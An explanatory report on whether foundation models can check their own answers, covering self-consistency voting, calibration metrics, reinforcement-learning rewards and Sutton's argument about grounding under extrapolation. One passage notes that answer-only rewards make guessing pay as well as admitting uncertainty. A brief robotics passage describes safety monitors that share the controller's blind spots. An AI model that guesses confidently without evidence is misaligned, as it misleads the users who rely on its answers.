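# Self-verification in foundation models and whether it keeps their outputs grounded when they extrapolate

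## What it means for a model to check its own answer

Self-verification, in the broad sense, means that an AI model checks its own answer. This report covers self-verification in foundation models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced that term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Large language models, which read and write text, are the main kind. Others generate images or video, or work on scientific data such as protein sequences.

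Checking matters because these models write false statements as fluently as true ones. Some researchers argue that a model with no reliable way to check itself is ungrounded once it leaves the conditions of its training. Testing that argument requires knowing how a model arrives at an answer, what its training rewarded, and what "check", "ungrounded" and "leaves the conditions" mean.

### How a language model produces an answer

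A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy customer-service system in *The Token Not Taken*, with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. Scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019 at temperature 1. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the system looks up the order every time. Under sampling, which draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, it chooses another action in more than a third of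 runs. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top probability to 0.869, and raising it to 2 lowers the top probability to 0.453.

The model adds the chosen token to the text and computes the next set of probabilities from the longer text. Early differences therefore affect later tokens. Two solutions to the same problem may diverge at the third word and end with different numbers.

Even greedy decoding does not guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, produced 80 distinct texts at temperature 0. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because a server processes many users' requests together, and the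 size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. When the order was held constant, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Queens is in New York City, so those answers differ in wording but agree in substance. Answers can also differ in substance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

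### What training rewards

Training usually has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer adjusts the model to give higher probability to the text in a very large collection. This means minimising the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability the model gives to a passage $x$ from the collection. This objective rewards a good fit to the text and has no separate term for truth.

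Kalai and colleagues prove that errors follow even when every sentence in the training text is true. For example, a model can't work out birthdays from a pattern, so if 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The same proof connects producing answers with judging them. It considers a rule that counts a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above a threshold, tested on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. If the model's probabilities match its training text well overall, the error rate in what it writes is at least roughly twice the rule's misclassification rate. So where the probabilities fail to separate valid statements from invalid ones, the model will write invalid ones.

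The second stage often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and the developer makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics, a program can extract the final answer and check it against the known value. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sampled 16 attempts at each question, rewarded correct final answers (and a required layout), and raised the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average. If four of the 16 are right, and we ignore the layout reward, the average reward is 0.25, and each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Over training, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The written solutions grew longer and came to include checks. In one, the model breaks off with "Wait, wait" and goes back over its algebra. A language model trained this way to write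 out a long chain of reasoning before it answers is called a reasoning model.

The reward depends only on the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) scores the chain of reasoning and the final answer separately, and only the answer's score enters the reward. A flawed chain that reaches the right answer therefore receives full reward. A check written inside the chain receives no reward of its own, so training favours it only to the extent that responses containing it end in correct answers more often.

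*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a correct solution in an unexpected format can fail this reward's comparison with the known value. The reward is also one for a right answer and zero for everything else, so any guess is at least as good as "I don't know". *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) counts this incentive as a key limitation of the method. After training, a user with a new question has no answer key, only the model's text and whatever checking the model or the user can add.

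### Four ways to check one multiplication

Suppose we sample five answers from a model to the question "What is 17 × 24?" and get 408, 408, 398, 408 and 418. The correct answer is 408.

*Self-consistency* compares these answers to the same question and returns the most common one, along with the share that agree (here 408, with three out of five). It does not check the arithmetic. Longer answers have to be compared by meaning, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that group sampled answers by meaning before measuring agreement.

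In *self-evaluation*, the model receives the question and one answer and gives the probability that the answer is right, such as 0.8 for the answer 408. The model can write this probability as text, or the researcher can ask it whether the answer is true and read the probability it assigns to the token "True".

In *self-verification* in the narrow sense, a model takes a question and a finished answer, and accepts or rejects the answer. The reliability of its verdict depends on the test it uses. Suppose the question is 17 × 24. Since 7 × 4 = 28, the product must end in 8. That test accepts the correct answer, 408, but it also accepts 398 and 418. A better test is whether the answer is divisible by 3. Since 24 is divisible by 3, the product must be too, and so must the sum of its digits. The digits of 408 add up to 12, those of 398 to 20 and those of 418 to 13, so only 408 passes.

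*Self-correction* takes the question and an answer and produces a new answer. It can correct 398 to 408, but it is also the only one of the four acts that can make a right answer wrong by rewriting it, as when it changes 408 to 418.

In practice the four acts overlap. A threshold turns a confidence of 0.8 into a verdict, and a reasoning model may judge and revise several times within a single text. In all four, the output comes from the same trained model that made any mistake. An external check is a test whose verdict does not come from a language model. It can be a calculator, a program run, a proof checker, a source document or an experiment.

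### Grounding

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes five meanings of "grounding" and treats as fundamental the philosophical question of how a word, or a vector inside a model, comes to be about anything in the world. Checking an answer involves a narrower sense, closest to what the paper calls epistemic grounding, the connection between language and stored knowledge. In this sense, an output is grounded when something other than the model's tendency to produce it connects it to the facts.

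An answer can be true without such a tie. If a model has no information on the birthdays of 365 obscure people and gives a plausible date for each, about one date will be right by luck. That answer is true, but nothing connects it to the person's birth, and a reader can't pick it out from the other 364. If someone then looks the person up in a register of births and finds the same date, the answer becomes grounded, even though its wording hasn't changed.

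An answer can be supported by its evidence and still be false, as when it is copied from a register that contains a misprint. For this reason, Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, separates support from truth. Given agreed evidence, a checker can often certify that an answer stays within it, but in the worst case no signal inside the model can certify that the answer is true.

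Coherence, or whether a step follows from the ones before it, is a third property. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) gives the example of an ungrounded step which states that the drummer Buddy Rich was born in Chicago, when the retrieved document gives New York. A next step that placed his birth in Illinois would still be coherent, because it follows from the Chicago claim.

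It is debatable whether an answer that comes straight from training counts as grounded. Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom err on Einstein's birthday, which many texts repeat. The model tends to get it right because true statements shaped its answer, and some authors would call that answer grounded in the training data. The stricter definition also requires an identifiable connection to the facts that is separate from training. The choice of definition hardly matters for Einstein's birthday, but it starts to matter for questions the training data don't cover.

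### Extrapolation and five kinds of novelty

Extrapolation means answering in conditions that training did not cover. Yang and colleagues describe the general situation as distribution shift, in which the inputs and answers a model meets in use follow a different probability distribution from those in training. When a model is trained on a large part of the public internet, outsiders can rarely establish what its training covered. A claim that a model extrapolates, or fails to, is therefore hard to assess without knowing what is new, which could be any of at least five things.

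1. **An unfamiliar context around a familiar problem.** A story about 17 crates of 24 glass eyes still calls for 17 × 24. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) calls success here contextual generalization.
2. **A new kind of task.** The prompt defines an operation that no textbook contains, such as "multiply the two numbers, then add the first", and asks for the result with 17 and 24. It is 425.
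3. **Greater difficulty.** The numbers have forty digits each, or the solution needs a longer chain of operations than any in training. The same paper reserves the word "extrapolative" for this case.
4. **Facts newer than the training data.** Yang and colleagues give the example of a model trained before 2023 which, when asked for Lionel Messi's team, may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami.
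5. **A problem with no known answer.** Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, so no answer key exists anywhere.

Different kinds of extrapolation need different checks. If a word problem about glass eyes requires multiplying 17 by 24, the model can use the same divisibility test as for 17 × 24 on its own, provided it recognises the multiplication. If Messi left Paris after the model's training data ends, rereading the answer won't reveal the error, and five samples may well agree that he still plays there. An unsolved problem has no known answer to compare with, but a model can still check a proposed proof line by line.

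### How to measure a check

The table shows 100 invented answers, 60 of them right, and the verdicts of a model that judged each one.

| Verdict | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Reject | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The *true positive rate* is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, here 54 out of 60, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 16 out of 40, or 40%. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are right, here 54 out of 70, or 77%. Keeping only accepted answers raises the share that are right from 60% to 77%, and this increase of 17 percentage points is the verifier gain.

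*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster, for whom it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Suppose the model gave a confidence of 0.9 to each of the 70 accepted answers and 0.3 to each of the 30 rejected ones. Since 77% of the accepted answers and 20% of the rejected ones are right, the model is overconfident in both groups. Expected calibration error, the usual summary, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size, and is 0.12 here.

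Confidence can be well calibrated and still not help in choosing between answers. A model that gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated, since 60 of them are right, but its confidence would not help find the wrong ones. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,296 pairs, and 1,008 are ties, so the AUROC is (1,296 + 504) / 2,400 = 0.75.

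Precision depends on how often the model answers correctly as well as on the verifier. If the same model answers only 10 of 100 much harder questions correctly, but still accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, it accepts 9 right answers and 36 wrong ones. Precision drops from 77% to 20%.

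## The argument that a model unable to check itself is ungrounded in new conditions

The idea that an AI must be able to check itself predates language models. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, put it forward in two short essays in November 2001. *Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001) states a "verification principle": an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it correct only as far as the system itself can verify it.

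Sutton's reason was practical. If a system can't check whether it is working properly, people have to find and fix its errors, so it can't grow beyond what they can monitor. His main target was hand-built databases of facts, such as CYC, a long-running project to write down common knowledge for computers. A database can store "birds have wings", but it can't check whether that is true.

Verification can also cover one part of a system and miss another. The chess program Deep Blue checked its moves by searching through possible continuations, but it never tested the formula it used to score positions, which people had tuned. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, by contrast improved its own scoring formula as it played.

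### Verification as acting and observing

In a note dated one day earlier, Sutton (2001) explained verification with the example of a robot that recognises chairs. If the robot has only a visual chair detector, people must tell it which objects are chairs. If it can also try to sit on an object and measure whether it succeeded, it can check the detector's classifications and correct them without help.

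Sutton described the knowledge of the robots of the time as grounded, because it was connected to sensing and action, but not verifiable. A robot might label something a doorway, fail to get through it, and go on labelling similar things as doorways. Knowledge that the robot cannot check can therefore still be grounded in Sutton's sense, but the robot has no way to correct its mistakes.

By 2025 Sutton was using "grounded" to describe the feedback itself. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) call a reward grounded when it comes from the environment, such as a resting heart rate or an exam result, rather than from a person's opinion of an action before its effects are seen. Without grounded feedback, they write, an agent becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They argue that a model trained to match human experts inherits the experts' errors. If it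 had been trained on the experts of 300 years ago, it would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms and would have needed experiments to get further.

### Sutton on language models

In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models have no ground truth. Someone who predicts an event can wait and see whether it happens. Sutton regards a language model's next-token prediction as a choice of what to say rather than a prediction of what the world will do in response.

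Patel objected that a model will predict a user's likely reply if asked. Sutton answered that the model won't change if the user then replies differently. Patel also pointed out that a model working on a mathematics problem may detect that its approach is wrong and start again.

I think they were partly talking about two kinds of change.

After reading that its forecast failed, a model can write a better one in the same conversation. Patel's examples concern this kind of correction in the text. Sutton's criticism concerns the model's parameters, which stay the same, so the next conversation starts without the correction.

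In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview with Sutton and a former student, Sutton raised the question of what keeps a system's knowledge correct. He answered that people correct a language model during the later stages of training and then freeze it. Sutton and Javed also hold a "big world hypothesis", which says that the world is so much more complex than any model that a frozen one will always meet situations nobody prepared it for.

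Richard Sutton made a narrower version of this argument in a May 2026 speech. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones, and said that "ordinary" generative AI lacks the evaluation step. He credited AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and Claude Code, which writes software, with true discovery. AlphaProof can test its attempts with a proof checker, and Claude Code can test its attempts by running the program.

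### The argument in four steps

Sutton's principle is about how a system maintains its knowledge over time. To reach a conclusion about single answers, the argument needs more steps:

1. Training ties a model's outputs to the facts only in cases that its data or rewards covered.
2. Outside those cases, only a check can tie an output to the facts.
3. Current models have no check that is independent of the process that produced the answer.
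4. So their outputs in new conditions are ungrounded.

The argument works well for the question about Lionel Messi's team. If the training data end before his move to Inter Miami, a model that names the new team is right only by luck. Defenders want to extend the argument to new conditions in general.

### Versions for science and for agents

Karthik Duraisamy, an engineer at the University of Michigan, applies a version of this argument to scientific discovery. *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Duraisamy, 2025) describes three gaps. The *abstraction gap* separates statistical patterns from the concepts that scientists use, such as conservation laws. The *reasoning gap* separates correlation from knowledge of what would happen if someone changed the system. For instance, the chemistry model ChemBERTa can predict a molecule's properties but can't simulate how changing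 one group of atoms would alter a reaction. The *reality gap* separates computation from the experiments that decide whether a theory is true.

Duraisamy claims that AI systems do well within the range of their training data but struggle to extrapolate beyond it, which discovery requires. This is a position paper with no new experiments. It also calls current systems useful to scientists, so it doesn't treat every unchecked output as worthless.

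Part of the case for the reality gap is weak. Duraisamy appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that no purely computational system can discover all truths about nature. Gödel proved that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and axioms that a program could list, can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements. This doesn't mean that the answers a system does give are disconnected from the facts, and a laboratory experiment wouldn't settle those statements. Duraisamy makes a better argument from history, that many internally coherent theories failed when scientists tested them.

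The National Academies' *Foundation Model Challenges* (2025), a chapter of a report on models for the US Department of Energy, covers models that predict how physical systems such as reactors and fusion plasmas behave. Users expect these models to extrapolate to new physical regimes, boundary conditions and shapes, an ability the chapter calls "largely aspirational in practice". Performance can fall when engineers change the mesh, the grid of points on which a simulation computes values. Physical laws don't explicitly govern the outputs, so a model can predict a flow that violates conservation of energy.

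The National Academies conclude that the methods engineers use to verify and validate traditional simulations don't carry over directly to foundation models. They have engineers compare the model's predictions with experiments and trusted simulations, and rely on it only where the evidence is sufficient. Elsewhere it can give advice or run in "shadow mode", in which engineers log its outputs without acting on them. This approach supports the worry about extrapolation, but it leaves the checking to people, which Sutton wanted to avoid.

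Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, come closest to the four steps. "Out-of-distribution" is the technical term for inputs that are unlikely under the training data. The usual response to such inputs is to adjust the model, by training it differently or by updating it during use. Wang and colleagues define the set of inputs that adjustment can handle:

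$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\Theta) = \{x : \mathbb{E}[L(f_{\theta'}(x), y)] \le \varepsilon \text{ for some } \theta' \in \Theta\}$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct output, and $f_{\theta'}$ is the model with parameters $\theta'$. $L$ measures the error, $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable average error, and $\Theta$ contains the parameter settings that developers can reach in practice. Inputs outside the set of inputs defined above lie beyond what Wang and colleagues call the parameter coverage ceiling. They give two kinds of example: questions that need missing information, such as recent events or private documents, and questions that need exact computation, such as multiplying very long numbers.

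The argument from missing information is convincing, because an update can add only what is in its data. The argument from exact computation is less convincing, because Silver and Sutton note that a language model can add intermediate steps to its own context and could in principle run any algorithm that way. A model that can't produce a forty-digit product in one step might still work it out digit by digit.

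Wang and colleagues propose "agentic" systems that diagnose what is unfamiliar about an input, choose a response, use a resource outside the model (such as a search engine or a calculator), and check the result, trying again if the check fails. They call the formal result that outside resources extend the set of manageable inputs "tautological by design", since it assumes resources that supply what the model lacks. They concede that such systems can fail in new ways, such as by retrieving the wrong document. They also withdraw an earlier claim that agentic methods can do everything that adjusting the model can.

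### Learned rules can reach beyond the data

A model can get a case right without having seen it in training. If training on short multiplications has produced a general procedure for multiplying and carrying, that procedure also gives the right product for longer numbers. The training data then tie the new answer to the facts indirectly, through the procedure, so the claim that training can ground answers only for the cases it covered is false.

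A general rule can predict well in one case and fail in another, as Newton's laws did in astronomy. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used them and irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune close to that position. He later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by an unseen planet that came to be called Vulcan, but Vulcan doesn't exist. Newton's laws turned out to be slightly wrong that close to the Sun, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit.

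Defenders of the argument can accept the Neptune example and point to Vulcan. The same person predicted both planets from the same well-tested laws, and it took telescopes to show which prediction was right. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises a related argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who holds that an AI trained to reduce prediction errors would have added Vulcan and kept Newton's laws. On his account, though, language models mainly lack physical experience from which to invent new axioms, and a better check on finished answers wouldn't supply it.

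Sutton doubts that models learn good rules. He said in the interview with Patel that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, finds a solution to the training problems, but nothing in it favours a solution that also works on other problems. Patel replied that models had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving Olympiad problems. Sutton answered that nobody knows what those models were trained on, and that if a problem has only one solution, finding it isn't generalization.

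The first half of that answer suggests the right experiment, which is to train a model on data the researchers control, leave out a whole range of cases, such as all numbers above twenty digits, and test it on those cases. High accuracy would show that the model had learned a rule that extends beyond its data, at least for that task. The second half is harder to accept, because many procedures fit every short multiplication in a training set but fail on longer ones, so a model that gets the longer ones right has learned one of the procedures that generalize.

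### A reliable process need not check itself

A mercury thermometer's readings follow the temperature even though it doesn't check them. Philosophers called reliabilists make a similar point about knowledge. They hold that whether a belief counts as justified, or as knowledge, depends on the reliability of the process that produced it (*Reliabilist Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). If a model multiplies correctly 99% of the time, a reliabilist can say that its answers are connected to the facts, even if nobody has checked them.

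One reply is that a process is reliable only under certain conditions. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so a mercury thermometer gives a wrong reading at −50 °C, and we need a second instrument to find that out. This is correct, but it doesn't prove enough to support the argument. It shows only that we need a check to find out whether a process still works in new conditions, and the process may work perfectly well before anyone checks.

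How much this matters depends on what "grounded" means. The strict definition requires a connection to the facts separate from training, so a correct forty-digit product is ungrounded until someone checks it, however good the model is at multiplying. This makes the second step of the argument nearly true by definition, but the conclusion is then only that nothing independent supports the answer, not that the answer is probably wrong. Under a looser definition, a reliable process is enough for grounding. Calling an answer ungrounded is then a more serious criticism, but the second step is false wherever the model has learned a reliable procedure. A conclusion reached under the strict definition therefore doesn't justify the more serious criticism.

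The modest conclusion still matters in practice. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model that tells a customer "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data. The package may well arrive on Tuesday, but the customer has no good reason to rely on the statement. The paper's remedy is for a model to assert things only as firmly as its evidence allows.

The input can also connect an answer to the facts without a check, for example when a user gives the model a recent article about Messi before it answers. But *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that a system that retrieves documents still has to judge which of them to use. That is easy with one trustworthy article, but the model needs a check again when it has ten articles that disagree.

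Experiments can provide evidence about the looser version of the second step. If a model's unchecked answers stay accurate as a task moves away from the training data, its process is reliable there without a check. The strict version follows from the definition, so no experiment can test it.

### Three meanings of "no check"

The claim that current models have no independent check could mean that they have no check at all. Wang and colleagues say this of models used alone, which they call "open-loop", meaning that nothing tests the output. That describes a model that answers immediately, but a reasoning model can write down an answer, test it (for example, by checking whether it is divisible by 3), and correct it before the user sees anything.

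The claim could also mean that models can check themselves, but unreliably. That is a matter of degree, which researchers can measure. *The Future of Facts* found that models often verify facts more reliably than they produce them, so a model's judgement can add information to its answers. It also found that small models such as GPT-5.4 Nano sometimes declined to answer a question but were less cautious when judging an answer to it. Even a poor check gives some information if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, so its unreliability doesn't show that all outputs are ungrounded.

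Finally, it could mean that the check has no contact with the world. This meaning is the closest to Sutton's, and it fits a language model without tools. It no longer fits once the system can run a program or search for a document, whether or not we call that self-verification. Wang and colleagues obscure this distinction when they list self-consistency among checks against "external evidence", because samples from one model all come from the same parameters, even if they agree for good reasons.

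Even when a model can sense the world, its safety checks may not be independent of it. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of models that control robots, notes that many safety mechanisms depend on the same sensors and internal representations as the controller they supervise. If a robot's camera misses a glass door, the controller may steer into it while a safety monitor using the same camera reports a clear path.

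To test this step, researchers would need to collect the answers a model gets wrong in new conditions and count how many its own check accepts. They could then give the same answers to a different model and to an external check. If the model's own check accepts far more of them than the others do, it shares the blind spots of the process that produced the answers.

### Checking the checker

If a model's answer needs a check and the same model performs it, the check seems to need checking too. In a standard philosophical example of what can go wrong, a driver reads "full" on the fuel gauge, concludes that the tank is full, and infers from this that the gauge was right. After ten days of this, the driver decides that the gauge is reliable, although nothing else has measured the fuel.

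Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, defends the view that we can gain knowledge from a reliable source before we know that it is reliable, and argues that denying this makes knowledge too intellectual an achievement. Olsson, in a guide to writings on reliabilism, explains that the regress doesn't arise under reliabilism because knowledge doesn't require a justified belief, so there is no chain of further beliefs to justify. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* concludes that the problem seems to have no completely satisfactory solution.

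In practice, how much a self-check helps a model depends on whether the check makes the same mistakes as the answer. The verifier in the earlier table of 100 invented answers accepted 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so 77% of the answers that passed were right. If a second run repeats every verdict, the share stays at 77%. But if the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first, about 49 right answers and 6 wrong ones pass both, and the share rises to 88%.

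A check can therefore be useful even when the same model performs it. A model that multiplied 17 by 24 and got 398 can find the error by casting out nines, a test that compares digit sums, because this uses a different calculation. If the model only rereads its working, it is more likely to repeat the mistake.

The regress returns when we ask how anyone knows the verifier's error rates. Measuring them requires questions with known answers, which unsolved problems don't have. We can measure the rates on familiar problems and assume they carry over to new ones, but that assumption is itself an extrapolation. Defenders of the argument have a strong point here. Even if a model's check works in new conditions, they can ask what reason we have to believe that it does, and the model's own verdicts can't give us one.

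### Mathematics and facts about the world

Two worlds could have identical texts until the day a model's training data ends, after which Messi moves to Miami in one and stays in Paris in the other. The same training produces the same model in both, so without new information, its answers and the results of any check it runs on itself have the same probabilities in both. If the model firmly answers "Paris" and accepts that answer, it is wrong in the world where Messi moved, and it cannot distinguish that world from the other.

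The product of 17 and 24 is 408 in both worlds, so a model can calculate it and check the result without learning anything new about the world. It can still make mistakes, but through inaccuracy rather than a lack of information. Sutton accepts a similar distinction. In the interview with Patel, Sutton called mathematics "more computational" and said that the consequences of actions in the empirical world have to be learned. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton added that in mathematics and games we already know what each permitted step does.

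According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, which checks each step. They count this as experience, even though AlphaProof never interacted with anything physical. So a check can be independent of the model without involving the physical world.

Many scientific questions fall between these cases. Known laws may allow a model to predict the strength of a new alloy, but the laws or the approximations may fail for that alloy, as Newton's laws failed near the Sun. Duraisamy's proposed system would check mathematical claims with proof checkers and claims about nature with simulations and experiments. For high-stakes uses, the National Academies regard physical experiments as the only definitive test of a prediction.

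Even experimental results need interpretation. Duraisamy points out that a chemical synthesis can fail because the compound is impossible to make, the model is wrong, or the equipment is out of calibration. Duraisamy therefore makes human judgement a permanent part of the system, whereas Sutton has aimed since 2001 for an AI that can keep its knowledge correct without people.

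## Self-consistency and what agreement between answers shows

A model can check an answer without outside help by solving the problem again. If its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next but its right answers coincide, the most common answer will be right more often than a single attempt. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, built a method on this idea. It has three steps:

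1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Sample many responses to the same question, instead of using greedy decoding.
3. Extract the final answer from each response and return the most common one.

If $a_i$ is the final answer in response $i$ out of $m$, the method returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 when response $i$ gives the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts votes.

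In one test question, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. Google's PaLM-540B answered 40 under greedy decoding because it subtracted only the first 20 miles. Two sampled responses reached the right answer, 25, by different methods. One calculated 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

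With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The accuracy of a much smaller model, UL2-20B, rose from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave the response, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, no better than counting votes equally, because the model gave similar probabilities to right and wrong responses.

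### The right answer must be the most common one

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority of five samples is right if at least three are right:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68$$

If each sample has a 60% chance of being right, majority voting raises accuracy to about 68% with five samples and about 98% with 101. If each sample has only a 40% chance of being right, voting lowers accuracy to about 32% with five samples and about 2% with 101.

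The right answer can still win the vote when a model is usually wrong, if there are more than two possible answers. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. With five samples and ties broken at random, the right answer wins about 60% of the time. With 40 samples, it wins about 99% of the time.

To win a vote over many samples, the right answer must be more probable than every other answer, but its probability can be below one half. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and one wrong answer has 45%, extra samples make the wrong answer more likely to win. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), the vote's accuracy on such a question approaches 0 as the number of samples grows, while the chance that at least one sample is right approaches 1. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026)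 tested GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B with nine samples per problem on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of the problems.

You can't tell from a model's average accuracy whether voting will help. For example, a model might have a 90% chance of being right on half of the two-option questions in a test and a 30% chance on the other half. A single answer is then right 60% of the time. A majority vote over many samples is almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second, so accuracy drops to about 50%.

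*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. If voters share training, methods or blind spots, the majority's error rate approaches a limit above zero as more voters are added. That limit is the probability that what they share leaves each voter more likely to be wrong than right. In the example, it is one half.

### Majority voting with newer models

Newer models make fewer mistakes for voting to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500 and found that accuracy rose from 98% with one response to 99.6% with 15, at about 15 times the cost. Loo considers this wasteful, though the error rate fell by four fifths. Loo had a second model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so part of the gain may come from that model's own judgement rather than from voting.

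In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested whether long reasoning changes the value of a vote among sampled answers. The open-weight Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, using the same parameters. Althoubi compared the two modes at two model sizes on five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem, and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if three of four wrong samples give one answer and the fourth gives another, three of the six possible pairs match, so the probability is 0.5.

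Turning on reasoning made the models wrong less often, but in all ten comparisons it also made their wrong answers match more often. For the larger model on MATH-500, the probability of a match was 0.49 with reasoning and 0.30 without.

On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one still closed about a quarter of the gap to 100% accuracy for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models gained fewer percentage points (1.1 against 3.5) because they started closer to 100%. Althoubi also tried seven ways of using confidence signals to improve the vote, across eight models and five benchmarks. None significantly beat plain vote counting in any of the 280 combinations.

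On difficult questions, voting among a model's answers often makes a wrong answer more likely. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Compared with a single sample, a vote among 64 lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one small model and 65.7% for another. Average accuracy can still rise in such a case, because a drop from 10% to 0% on one question is smaller than a rise from 60% to 100% on another.

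In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated how much small models could gain from an ideal rule for deciding when to vote. With five samples, this rule was 1.09 to 1.74 times as accurate as always voting and used less than a third of the computation. Such a rule isn't available in practice because it requires knowing the right answers.

More samples don't solve the problem. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains from majority voting quickly level off, and *The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain) found that voting did not fix the selection among eight samples on competition problems. Once the vote has settled on the model's most common answer to a question, further samples confirm that answer.

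### Disagreement as a warning

Instead of choosing an answer, a researcher can use the samples to find statements that the model is likely to have made up. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, did this for biographies written by GPT-3. They generated one main biography of each person and 20 more at a higher temperature. For each sentence in the main text, they then asked a language model whether each of the 20 samples supported it. A "yes" scored 0, a "no" scored 1 and any other reply scored 0.5. The sentence's score is the average:

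$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

Here $x_i^n$ is the score of sentence $i$ against sample $n$, and $N$ is 20. If a sentence gives a birth year that six of the 20 samples support, and the replies for the other 14 are "no", the sentence scores 0.7.

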